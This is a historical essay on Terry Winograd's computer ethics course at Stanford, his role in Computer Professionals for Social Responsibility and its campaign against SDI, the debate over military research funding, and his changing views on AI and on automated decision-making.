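# Terry Winograd's teaching on computers, ethics and public policy at Stanford

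## Why did a computer scientist begin teaching ethics?

Terry Winograd, born in 1946, is an American computer scientist who taught at Stanford University from 1973 until 2012. In the late 1980s, he and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started a course there called "Computers, Ethics and Social Responsibility". It was the first ethics course in Stanford's computer science department, and its descendant, CS 181 or "Computers, Ethics and Public Policy", was still running three decades later. The course grew out of Winograd's work with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of people in computing who feared that computers would help bring on a nuclear war. He was a founding member of CPSR and its president at about the time the course began.

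Winograd had made his name at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with SHRDLU, a program he wrote as a doctoral student in the late 1960s. A person typed instructions in ordinary English, such as "Pick up a big red block", and the program carried them out in a small simulated world of blocks and pyramids and answered questions about where things stood. This was startling when most people still used punched cards. But SHRDLU had a small vocabulary and could handle nothing beyond its blocks, a criticism that Winograd now accepts, according to strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017). He moved to Stanford in 1973, at first for a year to replace a professor on leave. He also consulted for Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto, from 1972 to 1983, according to Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). In 1976 he met Fernando Flores, a former Chilean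 minister, and they began attending informal lunches with the Berkeley philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both critics of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1986 Winograd and Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, in which they argued that nobody can build a machine that exhibits intelligence or even models it successfully. Winograd's own research moved to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers.

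Winograd's political concerns came several years before this change of mind about AI, which suggests the ethics course was not simply a by-product of it.

### Vietnam, Honeywell and military money

Winograd opposed the Vietnam War while he was at MIT, where the Defense Department paid for some of the laboratories around him. That funding made him uncomfortable, according to *CS + Ethics* (Lesiv, 2018), a Stanford student newspaper article that draws on an interview with him. He joined Computer People for Peace, an antiwar group within the computer industry, which protested outside Honeywell, a maker of cluster bombs as well as thermostats and computers. His wife, Carol Winograd, looked after people who got hurt. She was probably still a medical student at the time, since she finished her degree in about 1973.

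Computer People for Peace began in New York in 1968 or 1969 (histories differ) and had about 200 members, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*. In 1969 it petitioned the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, to oppose the war, discrimination in computing and the building of mass data banks. Joan Greenbaum, a programmer on its steering committee, told Kagan (2019), in *Mainframe, Interrupted*, that members also handed out leaflets at computing conventions and tried to organise a union of programmers and machine operators. They raised bail for Clark Squire, a programmer and one of the Black Panthers awaiting trial in New York, but the judge refused the money. The group had disbanded by 1974.

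Greenbaum's group was called "Computer Professionals for Peace" until October 1970, when members dropped "Professionals" because the word narrowed the group's reach and "smacked of elitism", according to *Computer People for Peace*, a web page with scans of the group's newsletter. CPSR used the word in its own name twelve years later. Greenbaum's group had hoped that operators and programmers, acting together as workers, could shut the machines down, whereas CPSR's members asked the public to listen to them because of their expertise.

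The protests at Honeywell drew some response from its employees. Szejman (1973), who had worked in the company's computer division for three years, described the mood there in *Workplace Politics*. In May 1972 about twenty employees went to a church in Lexington, near Boston, for a slide lecture on the automated battlefield. More than fifty then signed a request to hold a similar meeting on company premises, which management refused. Honeywell fired Szejman that June, citing incompetence. The account does not mention Winograd, so it confirms the setting but not Winograd's part in it. The evidence for that is mostly his own memory. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, cites a public conversation he held in 2016 as its source for his membership of Computer People for Peace.

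Military money still funded much of the research around Winograd after he moved to California. According to an estimate published by the Context Institute, the Defense Department funded about two-thirds of all computer science research in the United States and up to 90 per cent of the budget in leading departments, including Stanford's. PARC was one of the places where researchers could escape the pressure to apply for such grants. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd described his own part in obtaining funds from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. But Lesiv reports that he and Eric Roberts, a colleague who came to Stanford in 1990, decided categorically not to take Defense Department money. The refusal probably came after the funding, in which case Winograd knew from the inside the system he came to object to.

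### How CPSR began

The initiative for CPSR came from Severo Ornstein, an engineer at PARC who had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. In Ornstein's memoir *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2019) he recalls that soon after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 he began to fear for his life. Neither Washington nor Moscow seemed to him to grasp what nuclear weapons would do, and a blunder by one side or the other looked entirely possible. In October 1981, provoked by statements from Alexander Haig, he sent an email to everyone at PARC and announced a new discussion list. (The memoir has Haig as secretary of defense; he was secretary of state.)

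The people on the list were soon meeting regularly, and graduate students and researchers from Stanford and others from the industry joined them. Winograd was among them by July 1982. Finn and DuPont quote an email he wrote that month about what computer professionals could do to help the movement for nuclear disarmament. Because he wrote it at the time, it is much firmer evidence than the recollections of Honeywell. At a meeting in Palo Alto that summer, the group chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). In October its first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, circulated a statement of purpose in which the members deplored the use of their skills for weapons that added less to security than to "our common peril". Early in 1983 they registered CPSR as a non-profit organisation, opened an office in Palo Alto and began to publish a newsletter.

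Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) followed the model of Physicians for Social Responsibility, which doctors had formed in the 1960s to oppose nuclear weapons. CPSR copied its structure of local chapters and its way of arguing, which was to support a moral position with professional expertise. Physicians could speak with authority about what a nuclear explosion does to human bodies, and programmers about how often large programs fail. CPSR's guidelines confined it mainly to education and ruled out lobbying for particular bills.

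The members disagreed about how much to rely on technical arguments. Lucy Suchman, a co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, led discussions on whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith strongly favoured the technical case, especially where it showed the limits of what computers could do. An early advertisement in the *San Jose Mercury News* made that case, warning that a computer failure or human error could start an accidental nuclear war. Both positions rested on an idea of professional responsibility, meaning the duties people have because of their expertise and their part in building a system, beyond what an employer or the law requires. Winograd later lectured on that subject in the Stanford course.

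CPSR began organising in 1981 and incorporated in 1983, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019). Its founders came together because they feared an accidental war between two powers that already relied on computers to warn them of attack. Some accounts instead present the group as a response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that Reagan announced in March 1983. The notice of CPSR's closure, in Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, correctly dates the launch to 1981 but attributes it to two military programmes that did not exist until 1983. The confusion probably arose because CPSR incorporated in the year SDI was announced and then spent much of the decade fighting it. Lesiv writes that Winograd established the group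 in 1983, but Ornstein had called it together, and Winograd was an early member.

### The two programmes of 1983

SDI, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was meant to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles by detecting them and destroying them in flight, some of them in space. There would be so little time to respond that the response had to be automatic. By Finn and DuPont's figures, the government spent $22 billion on the programme over eight years. Estimates at the time put the full cost at $400 billion to $800 billion. The programme's strategic purpose was still unclear in Reagan's second term. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the proposed defence was never built.

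The Strategic Computing Initiative had a similar name and the same starting year, but it was a separate programme under DARPA. It paid for research on artificial intelligence and every layer of advanced computing, from circuits to the user's screen, and cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA attached three military applications to it: a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage a group of warships around an aircraft carrier. Finn and DuPont report that DARPA's managers included these to satisfy the generals and justify the programme to Congress.

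CPSR opposed both SDI and Strategic Computing, mainly because it believed nobody could make such software reliable enough to trust with decisions about war. Opposing Strategic Computing was more awkward for a university researcher. Many American scientists already thought SDI was impossible, but Strategic Computing came from managers who had long funded the field and knew it well. It also had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC, so speaking against it meant opposing colleagues' plans. Ornstein remembers that even SDI caused rifts between people who worked together.

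### Growth, and a question in 1989

Winograd served on CPSR's national board from 1984 to 1996 and was its president from 1987 to 1990. The group was largest in those years, with 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members in 1988–89. By then its work had expanded beyond nuclear weapons to include privacy, working conditions and the FBI's crime database.

The Cold War was easing by the autumn of 1989, when Winograd asked the closing session of CPSR's annual meeting what the group was for now. He described its early work as an effort to avert imminent dangers from computing, and urged members to look for new ways of using computers "to benefit people everywhere". This was a different task from warning people against a weapon, and CPSR never quite agreed on it. Foundation grants had dried up, and the group might not have been able to pay its staff. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation,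 a new and well-funded organisation for civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on that cause, the largest single donation in CPSR's history.

The money kept CPSR going, but Winograd disliked the direction. In a statement to the other leaders in February 1991, he complained that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work, using legal and social arguments to which his own professional knowledge could add little. He suggested splitting the organisation in two. His complaint shows that he took the word "professional" in the group's name literally. He thought CPSR's claim to be heard depended on its members knowing something about computers that others did not. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and to 1,800 by 1995, and CPSR dissolved in May 2013.

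### Stanford in the late 1980s

In 1985, before Winograd became president of CPSR, his department moved from Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences to its School of Engineering. According to Lesiv, computer science was the only major in the engineering school without an ethics requirement. The department was still small and did not graduate its first majors until 1986. Those students were entering a field in which the Pentagon was the largest source of research money, but their major did not require them to think about what that meant.

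Winograd had no training in moral philosophy, but he found a partner in Nissenbaum, whom he met through the faculty committee for symbolic systems. He had helped create this undergraduate major, which combined computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology. It was still small in 1987, when Reid Hoffman, who later founded LinkedIn, became the eighth student to enrol. Nissenbaum had recently finished her doctorate and held a post at Stanford with no prospect of tenure. Both were interested in looking at computing from the perspective of other disciplines, and they decided to bring some of the major's mix of subjects into the computer science department, which Lesiv describes as insular and highly specialised.

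Lesiv's account of their motives came some thirty years later, and the link from Honeywell and CPSR to the classroom is partly inferred from the order of events. The course's title, "Computers, Ethics and Social Responsibility", is better evidence. Its last two words came from the name of CPSR, which Winograd was leading and which had taken them from Physicians for Social Responsibility.

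## What did the Stanford course teach, and how?

Accounts of when "Computers, Ethics and Social Responsibility" began differ by about three years. In Stanford Engineering's *How the Computer Science Department is teaching ethics to its students*, written more than thirty years later, John Mitchell, then chair of the department, dated it to 1986. But Stanford News' *How a new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science* says the *San Jose Mercury News* reported on the launch in 1989, and quotes the reporter, Tom Philp, on what the students would discuss.

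The later date is more likely. Philp was writing at the time, and Lesiv also puts the start a few years after 1986, when the department's first majors graduated. Mitchell may have been thinking of 1986. Both dates would fit if there was an earlier trial version. Winograd kept an undated folder called "Computers and Society" among his course files, but it's unclear from the label what he used it for. If the course began in 1989, it started the same year Winograd was asking CPSR's members what their group was for.

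The course was probably numbered CS 201. Hartwig and Johnson (2013), in *Guide to the Terry Allen Winograd Papers*, list three folders of CS 201 material, a folder of handouts and a course reader from 1991, though they do not give the course's title. Eric Roberts, who took the course over from Winograd, notes in *CS 181*, his web page for the later version, that it was numbered CS 201 until 2008–09. He does not say how far back the number went, and the oldest student projects on his page date from 1995–96. The 1991 reader could be Roberts's, since he had arrived at Stanford the year before. But so many folders look more like the files of someone who taught the course than of someone interested in a colleague's.

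### Two teachers

Nissenbaum had a doctorate in philosophy from Stanford and had held a postdoctoral fellowship at its Center for the Study of Language and Information, according to SourceWatch's *Helen Nissenbaum*. She taught the moral theory, covering utilitarianism and Kant. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good or harm it does to everyone it affects. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that some acts are wrong whatever their results, because nobody could want everyone to behave that way or because they treat people merely as tools.

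Winograd lectured on professional responsibility, the duties programmers have in addition to the general duties between people that Kant and the utilitarians wrote about.

The class spent much of its time in discussion. Computer science majors did not yet have to study ethics, so the students had chosen to take the course, and Lesiv describes them as people who wanted to hear these two teachers on these subjects. That must have made discussion easier, but it also meant that the course mostly reached students who already thought the subject mattered and missed those who planned to work on missile software without considering the ethics.

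Philp gave three examples of questions they would discuss. Was it all right to pass around copies of copyrighted software? Should it bother them if their work had military uses? Should they still hand in a project on time if they feared that its bugs could ruin other people's work?

All three concern choices that an individual programmer makes. A student could have faced the first that same evening, and Winograd had faced the second himself, over Pentagon research money. The third was a small-scale version of CPSR's argument against SDI, which Finn and DuPont explain was that nobody could test SDI's software properly before a real attack.

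### Handing in a program that may be faulty

The following is a reconstruction, with invented figures, of how a class might have worked through the third question. A student has written a program that 200 people will use to keep their records, and it is due on Friday. The program destroyed a file once during testing, and the student has not been able to reproduce the problem.

A consequentialist would compare the likely harm from each choice. Suppose the program has 200 users, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the fault will occur and each user will lose 20 hours of work. The expected loss from handing the program in is then 0.02 × 200 × 20, or 80 hours. If a week's delay would lose each user half an hour, the total loss from waiting is 100 hours, so the student should meet the deadline. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss from handing it in rises to 200 hours, and the student should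 wait. But the student has no good way of telling whether the chance is 2 or 5 per cent. The student could also hand the program in with a warning. If each user then spent ten minutes making a back-up copy, that would take about 33 hours in total, which is better than delaying or giving no warning, as long as the copies work.

A Kantian would look at the principle behind the act. A student who keeps quiet is following a rule such as "when a deadline is close, pass off doubtful work as sound". If everyone followed it, delivering a program would no longer convince anyone that it worked, and the pretence would fail. The student is also using the 200 people, who cannot agree to a risk they do not know about. So silence is wrong whether the figure is 2 per cent or 5. A warning removes the deception but does not settle how much testing the student owed these people. Almost all large programs contain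 errors, so a programmer who waited for certainty would never deliver anything.

The professional answer starts from the student's role. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the duties that come with a social role "role-responsibility", and his analysis underlies many discussions of computing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Users cannot inspect the code, so they depend on the programmer to test it, record the failure and report it to whoever set the deadline. Some of these duties hold even if the customer accepts the risk. For example, if the program controls a hospital machine, a manager who accepts the risk is putting patients' lives in danger.

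On any of these views, the student should tell people about the fault. The views start to differ if a manager orders the student to deliver the program and say nothing. A consequentialist has to reweigh the consequences, including the risk to the student's job, while a Kantian still refuses to deceive anyone. Someone who takes professional duties seriously also has to decide whether to report the fault to the manager's superiors, and perhaps to the public.

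### What Winograd kept and published

Roger Boisjoly had faced a decision of this kind in January 1986, when he and other engineers at a rocket contractor argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven people on board died. Winograd kept a videotape of a talk Boisjoly gave at MIT. Hartwig and Johnson list it under "Teaching files", with tapes of a 1986 debate at Stanford on SDI and one called "Star Wars Research: A University Perspective".

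These tapes fit Philp's questions well, but the heading doesn't prove that Winograd showed any particular tape to students, because the same boxes hold conference videos, demonstrations of Xerox products and an interview with Winograd himself. He also kept folders on military funding at MIT and Stanford, on a pledge about SDI at Stanford, and on a conference about the ethics of scientific research for the military. The folders, which Hartwig and Johnson list under publications, show that he had plenty of material on the second question, whether or not he assigned it.

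CPSR kept some of the same material. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019) lists folders labelled "Boisjoly", "Course syllabi" and "Computing, ethics, and social responsibility". The group and the course probably shared material, since CPSR's president was teaching the course.

Winograd also used CPSR to help people who wanted to teach the subject elsewhere. In 1990 CPSR published *Computing and Social Responsibility*, a 142-page collection of detailed syllabuses from a variety of courses, which he compiled with Batya Friedman of Mills College in Oakland (Friedman and Winograd, 1990). It probably included the Stanford syllabus, though the catalogue entry does not list the contents.

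By 1992 a research centre at Southern Connecticut State University was selling the collection, with three videotapes and a second book, as part of a $525 "Starter Kit" for computer science teachers. In *Computer Ethics*, Giordano and Clark (1992) forwarded the centre's announcement to an email list for humanities scholars. The body that accredited American computer science degrees now required them to cover the social and ethical implications of computing, and the centre offered the kit as a way to meet the requirement. Winograd and Nissenbaum's students had chosen to take the course, but many of the teachers who bought the kit would have been planning compulsory classes, perhaps on a subject they had never studied.

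### After Nissenbaum left

Nissenbaum left Stanford within a few years. Lesiv says she left for a tenure-track post at New York University, but she went to Princeton first. She was teaching there in 1996 and 1999, and she was associate director of its Center for Human Values before she joined NYU, according to *Helen Nissenbaum*, a profile by the privacy group EPIC. Her job at Stanford had no prospect of tenure, so the course had depended from the start on someone who was likely to leave.

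Winograd then gave up the course because he did not feel expert enough to cover all the material alone. "I'm not a philosopher," he told Lesiv. He said this more than 25 years later, but it fits his 1991 complaint to CPSR's leaders about the group's civil liberties work, when he was also reluctant to speak beyond his expertise. He may also have been busy with other teaching, since his files for CS 247, a course in HCI, start in 1991–92. He stayed interested in the subject, and his 29-page Stanford report, *Computers, ethics, and social responsibility* (Winograd, 1992), has the same title as the course.

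Nissenbaum reused the title "Computers, Ethics, and Social Responsibility" for a Princeton course in spring 1996, with two classes a week and a discussion leader from the sociology department. The syllabus, *CS 291* (Nissenbaum, 1996), had six parts: risk and responsibility, ethical theory, ownership of software, privacy, computer crime and networks. Students wrote four papers of six to eight pages, which together counted for 60 per cent of the grade. They also presented a case to the class and sat a final exam.

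The week-by-week schedule from Princeton University began with general essays on computer ethics, including Winograd's. A long list of readings on risk followed, several of them by people close to CPSR's campaigns. Alan Borning wrote about computer failure and nuclear war. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, wrote about why a program proved correct may still do the wrong thing. David Parnas co-wrote another reading, on how to evaluate systems that people's lives depend on. He had resigned from an advisory panel on SDI because he thought its goals were unattainable, and CPSR had circulated his reports.

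The next class dealt with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Students also read Nissenbaum on accountability and several essays on professional codes. They handed in their first paper on 1 March, five days before the class on duty-based and consequentialist theories, so Nissenbaum's Princeton students had to argue about cases before she taught them the theory.

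After the spring break, the class discussed copying software. They read a standard software licence, Nissenbaum's essay "Should I copy my neighbor's software?" and Richard Stallman's argument that all software should be free. On privacy, they read Orwell's *1984* and two opposing articles on whether the government should compare its databases to look for fraud. The last reading was E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", about people who depend completely on a machine that is breaking down.

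The Princeton course clearly covered two of Philp's three questions, but it had no separate section on military work. Nuclear war came up mainly as an example of what could happen if computers failed, while the internet took up the last two weeks of classes. Winograd may have been more interested in the military question than Nissenbaum was, but the Cold War had also ended by then. A syllabus from 1996 is also weak evidence of what Nissenbaum taught at Stanford several years earlier. She kept both the title and Winograd's essay for at least three more years, since both appear in Nissenbaum (1999), in *Computers, Ethics, and Social Responsibility*.

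Winograd later taught a seminar for first-year students, CS 47N, "Computers and the Open Society". In autumn 2009 each student picked a topic, became the class's expert on it and blogged about it. Winograd also kept a blog for the class. The reading included part of *The Future of the Internet* by Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who joined the students for a session. For a discussion of identity online, Winograd pointed the students to *The Media Equation*, in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argue that people respond to computers much as they do to other people. For the week on the virtual world Second Life, he invited one of its creators, Cory Ondrejka.

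The seminar relied more on guests and the news than on moral theory, which may be why Winograd was willing to teach it without a philosopher. He posted an article about a British council whose staff secretly followed a mother of three for more than three weeks because they suspected she had lied about her address to get a child into a school. The day after a class about the internet, he posted a report from Sweden, where a mistake during routine maintenance had made web addresses ending in .se unreachable. Engineers corrected the central record within about an hour, but many people still had trouble the next day because internet providers had stored copies of the faulty data.

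## What did Winograd argue about responsibility, military work and automation?

Winograd's seminar examples were about people who had no part in designing the systems that affected them, and he thought designers owed them more than a program that ran correctly. In 2017 he put this to strategy+business as a question: "What are you producing for the person who's using your system?" He argued that a system creates a world beyond what appears on the screen, one its users have to enter. Designers, he said, should be conscious of what they are creating and keep asking what works in it.

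The Coordinator, an email program launched in 1986 by Flores's company, shows how much a designer can decide for other people. Winograd had taken a year's leave to help start the company. The program made office workers give each email a label, such as "request" or "offer". The company wanted the labels to make cooperation easier, and the program had loyal users. But the labels could also help a manager check who had failed to answer a request. This could happen while the program was working correctly, so ordinary testing would not reveal it.

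Winograd also thought that a project's intellectual interest was not enough to justify it. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), conducted in February 2000, he said that Marvin Minsky, his old mentor at MIT, pursued higher intelligence as a value in itself, whereas he himself had always been more political and put other human values first. According to Tech Policy Lab's *My Politics as a Technologist* (2016), he returned to the relation between politics and expertise in a public discussion with Alan Borning in November 2016. For people like Borning, responsibility included building useful things as well as refusing to build harmful ones. Borning had written about computer failure and nuclear war in the 1980s, and later worked on tools for the public such as OneBusAway, which gives passengers live bus information.

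In *What's up with AI*, a talk for the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) quoted a former OpenAI employee who defended the video app Sora with an argument open to any programmer, that if one person refuses, somebody else will do the work. His spare slides included a passage in which Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, called this excuse "morally bankrupt". In another passage, Weizenbaum held that each person must act as if the whole future of humanity depended on them.

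That rule is demanding, and one person's refusal may change nothing. Opponents of SDI tried to overcome this by refusing together. In *Statement on Star Wars*, Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) urged other scientists and technical staff to join eight signatories from Berkeley in refusing to work on the programme. Petitions on several campuses later merged into one.

### Why CPSR thought nobody could trust SDI

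Winograd told Vendelø that SDI rested on assumptions about computing "that were not valid", and that CPSR picked this up as the key issue. The group's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Software as large as SDI's would still contain errors when it went into service.
2. Testing could not find enough of them, because only a real nuclear attack would reproduce the conditions.
3. A failure could be catastrophic, and people would have no time to correct it.
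4. So nobody should rely on such a system to defend a country against nuclear attack.

Few programmers would dispute that large programs contain errors. Most become reliable because people use them, complain about what goes wrong and get a corrected version. SDI would have had no such period of use and correction. Its builders could have simulated only the attacks they thought of, and an enemy would have had every reason to try something else. CPSR made the point about unexpected attacks in its training packet for speakers, according to Finn and DuPont. Roberts, then a member of the Boston chapter, asked in a contribution to the 1987 book *Computers in Battle* whether anyone could trust the software "to perform correctly the first time it is used under realistic conditions", as Lesiv reports.

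How bad a failure would be depended partly on what people wanted from SDI. Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". If an enemy launched 5,000 warheads and the system destroyed 95 per cent of them, the remaining 250 could still destroy most large American cities. A supporter who only wanted to make an enemy less sure of success might accept 95 per cent, so CPSR's argument was strongest against the near-perfect shield that Reagan had described. A partial defence could also have fired when there was no attack, as easily as a complete one.

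When Parnas, then at the University of Victoria, resigned from the advisory panel in 1985, he criticised the panel as well as the software. He wrote in his resignation letter that at the first meetings he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone", and that several speakers could not hide their delight at the endless technical problems that an unattainable goal would give them. Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. This probably made him a more valuable ally, because it was harder to dismiss his doubts about the software as general opposition to defence work.

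John McCarthy, who had set up Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed with the critics. In a letter of July 1985, McCarthy (1985) accused them of "speaking beyond their competence" to support the campaign against SDI. In a later letter, McCarthy (1987) responded to Winograd, whom the *Stanford Daily* had quoted as saying that people who understood computer systems agreed that the computer part of SDI could not work. McCarthy replied that he was a computer scientist and did not agree. He added that nobody could yet discuss the specific problem, because there were no definite proposals about the physics, including whether the system would be on the ground or in space.

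McCarthy's dissent alone showed that Winograd had overstated the agreement. McCarthy's point about the physics is weaker, since any version of the system would have had its first full trial in a nuclear war. It is a reason not to say flatly that SDI "can't work". But CPSR's argument depended only on the more modest claim that nobody could know beforehand whether SDI would work, and the group had good grounds for that.

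An objection based on reliability disappears if engineers solve the technical problem. This troubled CPSR's members when they debated whether to call military computing unworkable or wrong. But the technical case could win over people like Parnas, who might have ignored a moral appeal.

In practice CPSR's leaders combined technical and moral arguments. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 that AI systems, like all computer systems, might act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, so they opposed using them "for decision-making in situations of potentially devastating consequence". Most of their argument is technical, but its conclusion depends on a moral judgment about which risks people may impose on others. Winograd's own objections to military work went beyond reliability, as did those of the people who protested outside Honeywell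 over its cluster bombs.

### Should researchers take military money?

According to Lesiv, Winograd and Roberts refused Defense Department money because they thought the consequences of doing research for the military were too serious, and because they were troubled by how much the military influenced the development of computer science. The second reason would apply even to a project with no obvious use in war.

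The military's influence on academic computer science was growing. In 1976 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, paid for most basic research in the field, according to *Military direction of academic CS research*, a viewpoint article in a professional journal. By 1985 its share was much smaller than the Defense Department's. The Context Institute also described a shift from basic research with many commercial uses to work on specific military requirements.

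CPSR's newsletter published Winograd's "Some Thoughts on Military Funding" in 1984. His longer essay, "Strategic Computing Research and the Universities", came out as a Stanford report in 1987 and then in a 1989 book that Jacky co-edited. In 1991 Charles Dunlop and Rob Kling reprinted it in *Computerization and Controversy*, in the part on ethics and professional responsibilities, according to *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*. They evidently saw a researcher's choice of funder as a matter of professional responsibility, like the quality of the work.

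Supporters of Strategic Computing could accept that the money would change the field, because they wanted it to. Finn and DuPont give the example of Mark Stefik, a researcher at PARC, who saw a chance to change computer science for generations. Jacky accused the programme's academic defenders of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections".

In May 1987, a group called STAND wanted to "expose SDI research on campus" and create a political climate that would make such research difficult. McCarthy (1987) raised a different objection in another letter, asking what academic freedom the group would allow people who felt some obligation to help with defence. This is a good question for anyone organising a boycott, but a weaker objection to Winograd's decision about his own grants, which left his colleagues free to apply for theirs.

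Beusmans and Wieckert (1989), in *Computing, research, and war*, took a position between Winograd's and McCarthy's. They argued that computer professionals' specialised knowledge gives them power, and with it responsibilities to society. In their view, acting responsibly means paying attention to the political setting of one's work, reflecting on it and debating it openly. It does not require everyone to turn down military support or employment, though some people are justified in doing so. They had taught an undergraduate course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, probably two years before Winograd and Nissenbaum's course began. One of their students later wrote that they had had to think seriously about "what I am willing and not willing to do".

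The disagreement is about how much a researcher contributes to a weapon by accepting military funding. The contribution is easier to see in Strategic Computing, whose three military applications were chosen to drive development of the underlying technology. Someone who improved computer vision under the programme was helping the army towards a self-driving vehicle, whatever else the work was good for. A looser grant for basic research has a much weaker connection to weapons, and refusing it may only pass the money to someone with fewer scruples. Winograd's reasons seem strong enough to justify his own refusal, but they don't establish that everyone had a duty to refuse.

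Refusing was also riskier for some people than for others. Finn and DuPont report that some CPSR members lost opportunities because military funding was so widespread, and that a major computing conference denied the group a booth. Winograd had been an associate professor since 1979 and had consulted at PARC for some years. A new researcher in a department that depended on the Pentagon would have risked much more.

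Winograd had earlier benefited from military money, the main source of support for American AI research since about 1960, and had helped to obtain some of it from DARPA. He told Vendelø that large umbrella programmes funded the AI laboratories at both MIT and Stanford, so researchers didn't have to justify each project and could do much as they liked. SHRDLU, with its toy blocks, came out of this system. A researcher could accept money on those terms and still object to a programme to build a system for managing naval battles. But military funding had made Winograd uncomfortable even at MIT, so the change in terms can't fully explain his objection. He may also have become less willing to tolerate the discomfort.

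His refusal may not have been complete afterwards, either. In the 1990s he was one of the principal investigators of Stanford's Digital Libraries project. Its working papers include the 1998 paper he wrote with Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Rajeev Motwani on PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine. The National Science Foundation led the federal programme that supported the project, but DARPA and NASA also contributed. Web search is very different from missile defence, and Winograd may have felt that a shared programme under a civilian agency did not count. Even so, Lesiv's description of him as refusing "categorically" is probably too strong for his whole career.

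### Can a machine be intelligent?

When Vendelø asked whether CPSR had anything to do with his leaving AI, Winograd said the two issues were "really separate". CPSR was a political organisation and took no position on whether the theory of AI was right.

Winograd came to reject the theory that understanding is the manipulation of symbols. SHRDLU, for example, stored facts about its blocks as symbols and applied rules to them. Dreyfus argued that this could not work outside a toy world, because even a children's story depends on background knowledge that nobody knew how to write down. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things by being involved with them in the world. Winograd and Flores adopted much of this argument in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. They added the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana's idea that thinking is part of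 how a living thing copes with its surroundings, rather than an internal picture of them.

Winograd and Flores concluded in 1986 that nobody could build an intelligent machine, but Winograd soon became more cautious. In *Thinking machines*, an essay from about 1990, he attributed AI's limits to its guiding philosophy, not to silicon or logic. He argued that AI "as now conceived" was limited to a particular kind of intelligence, which he likened to bureaucracy. By 2000 he was telling Vendelø that he saw no ultimate limits. He described the brain as a very complex mechanical system and expected intelligent machines to come eventually, though they might be a hundred or a thousand years away.

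The 1986 conclusion has turned out to be false as a claim about what machines can do. In 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. By late 2026 AI systems were solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It would be very odd to deny that these systems exhibit intelligent behaviour.

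The criticism of symbolic AI has lasted better. The systems that succeeded learn from huge amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules about the world. Winograd partly foresaw this in 2000, noting that dictation programs had reached up to 90 per cent accuracy using statistics, without logical understanding. He expected processing power to produce more successes of that sort. But he was wrong to think that AI in the fuller sense would have to come from biology and not from "more computer development".

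In 2025 Winograd returned to the book's argument in a lecture at Berkeley, "What Computers Can (and Still Can't) Do". According to sendfull, a newsletter on product design, he quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". In the Topos talk later that year he listed ten qualities that might separate people from computers, including consciousness, understanding and desire, and then added "care". Better performance does not refute the claim that machines lack care, because a machine could prove a theorem without caring whether it was true. The claim is also much harder to test than the one he made in 1986.

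### Handing decisions to machines

Winograd's warning about automation concerns what people do with machines, so the failure of the 1986 thesis doesn't undermine it. He told strategy+business in 2017 that the worry should be that people are "choosing to give control" to systems without human wisdom or judgment. He gave the example of a bank that lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan. No person is involved once the algorithm is written, so the only human considerations are those somebody put into it. He said people hand over the decision because it is more efficient and "we've decided we're not going to bother", not because computers are malevolent.

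A more capable system makes this more tempting. If the algorithm is usually right, the bank has less reason to pay someone to look at the applications, and a customer whose case is unusual has nobody to appeal to. This resembles Winograd's comparison of AI with bureaucracy. A clerk may apply every rule correctly and still treat someone badly because the rules don't cover that person's situation.

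Human loan officers can be careless or prejudiced, and a good algorithm might treat applicants more fairly. Winograd's complaint that the system lacks human judgment does not answer this objection, since human judgment may be the problem. His point about removing the person from the decision is stronger, because even if decisions are fairer on average, an applicant may need someone who can explain a decision, change it and take responsibility for it.

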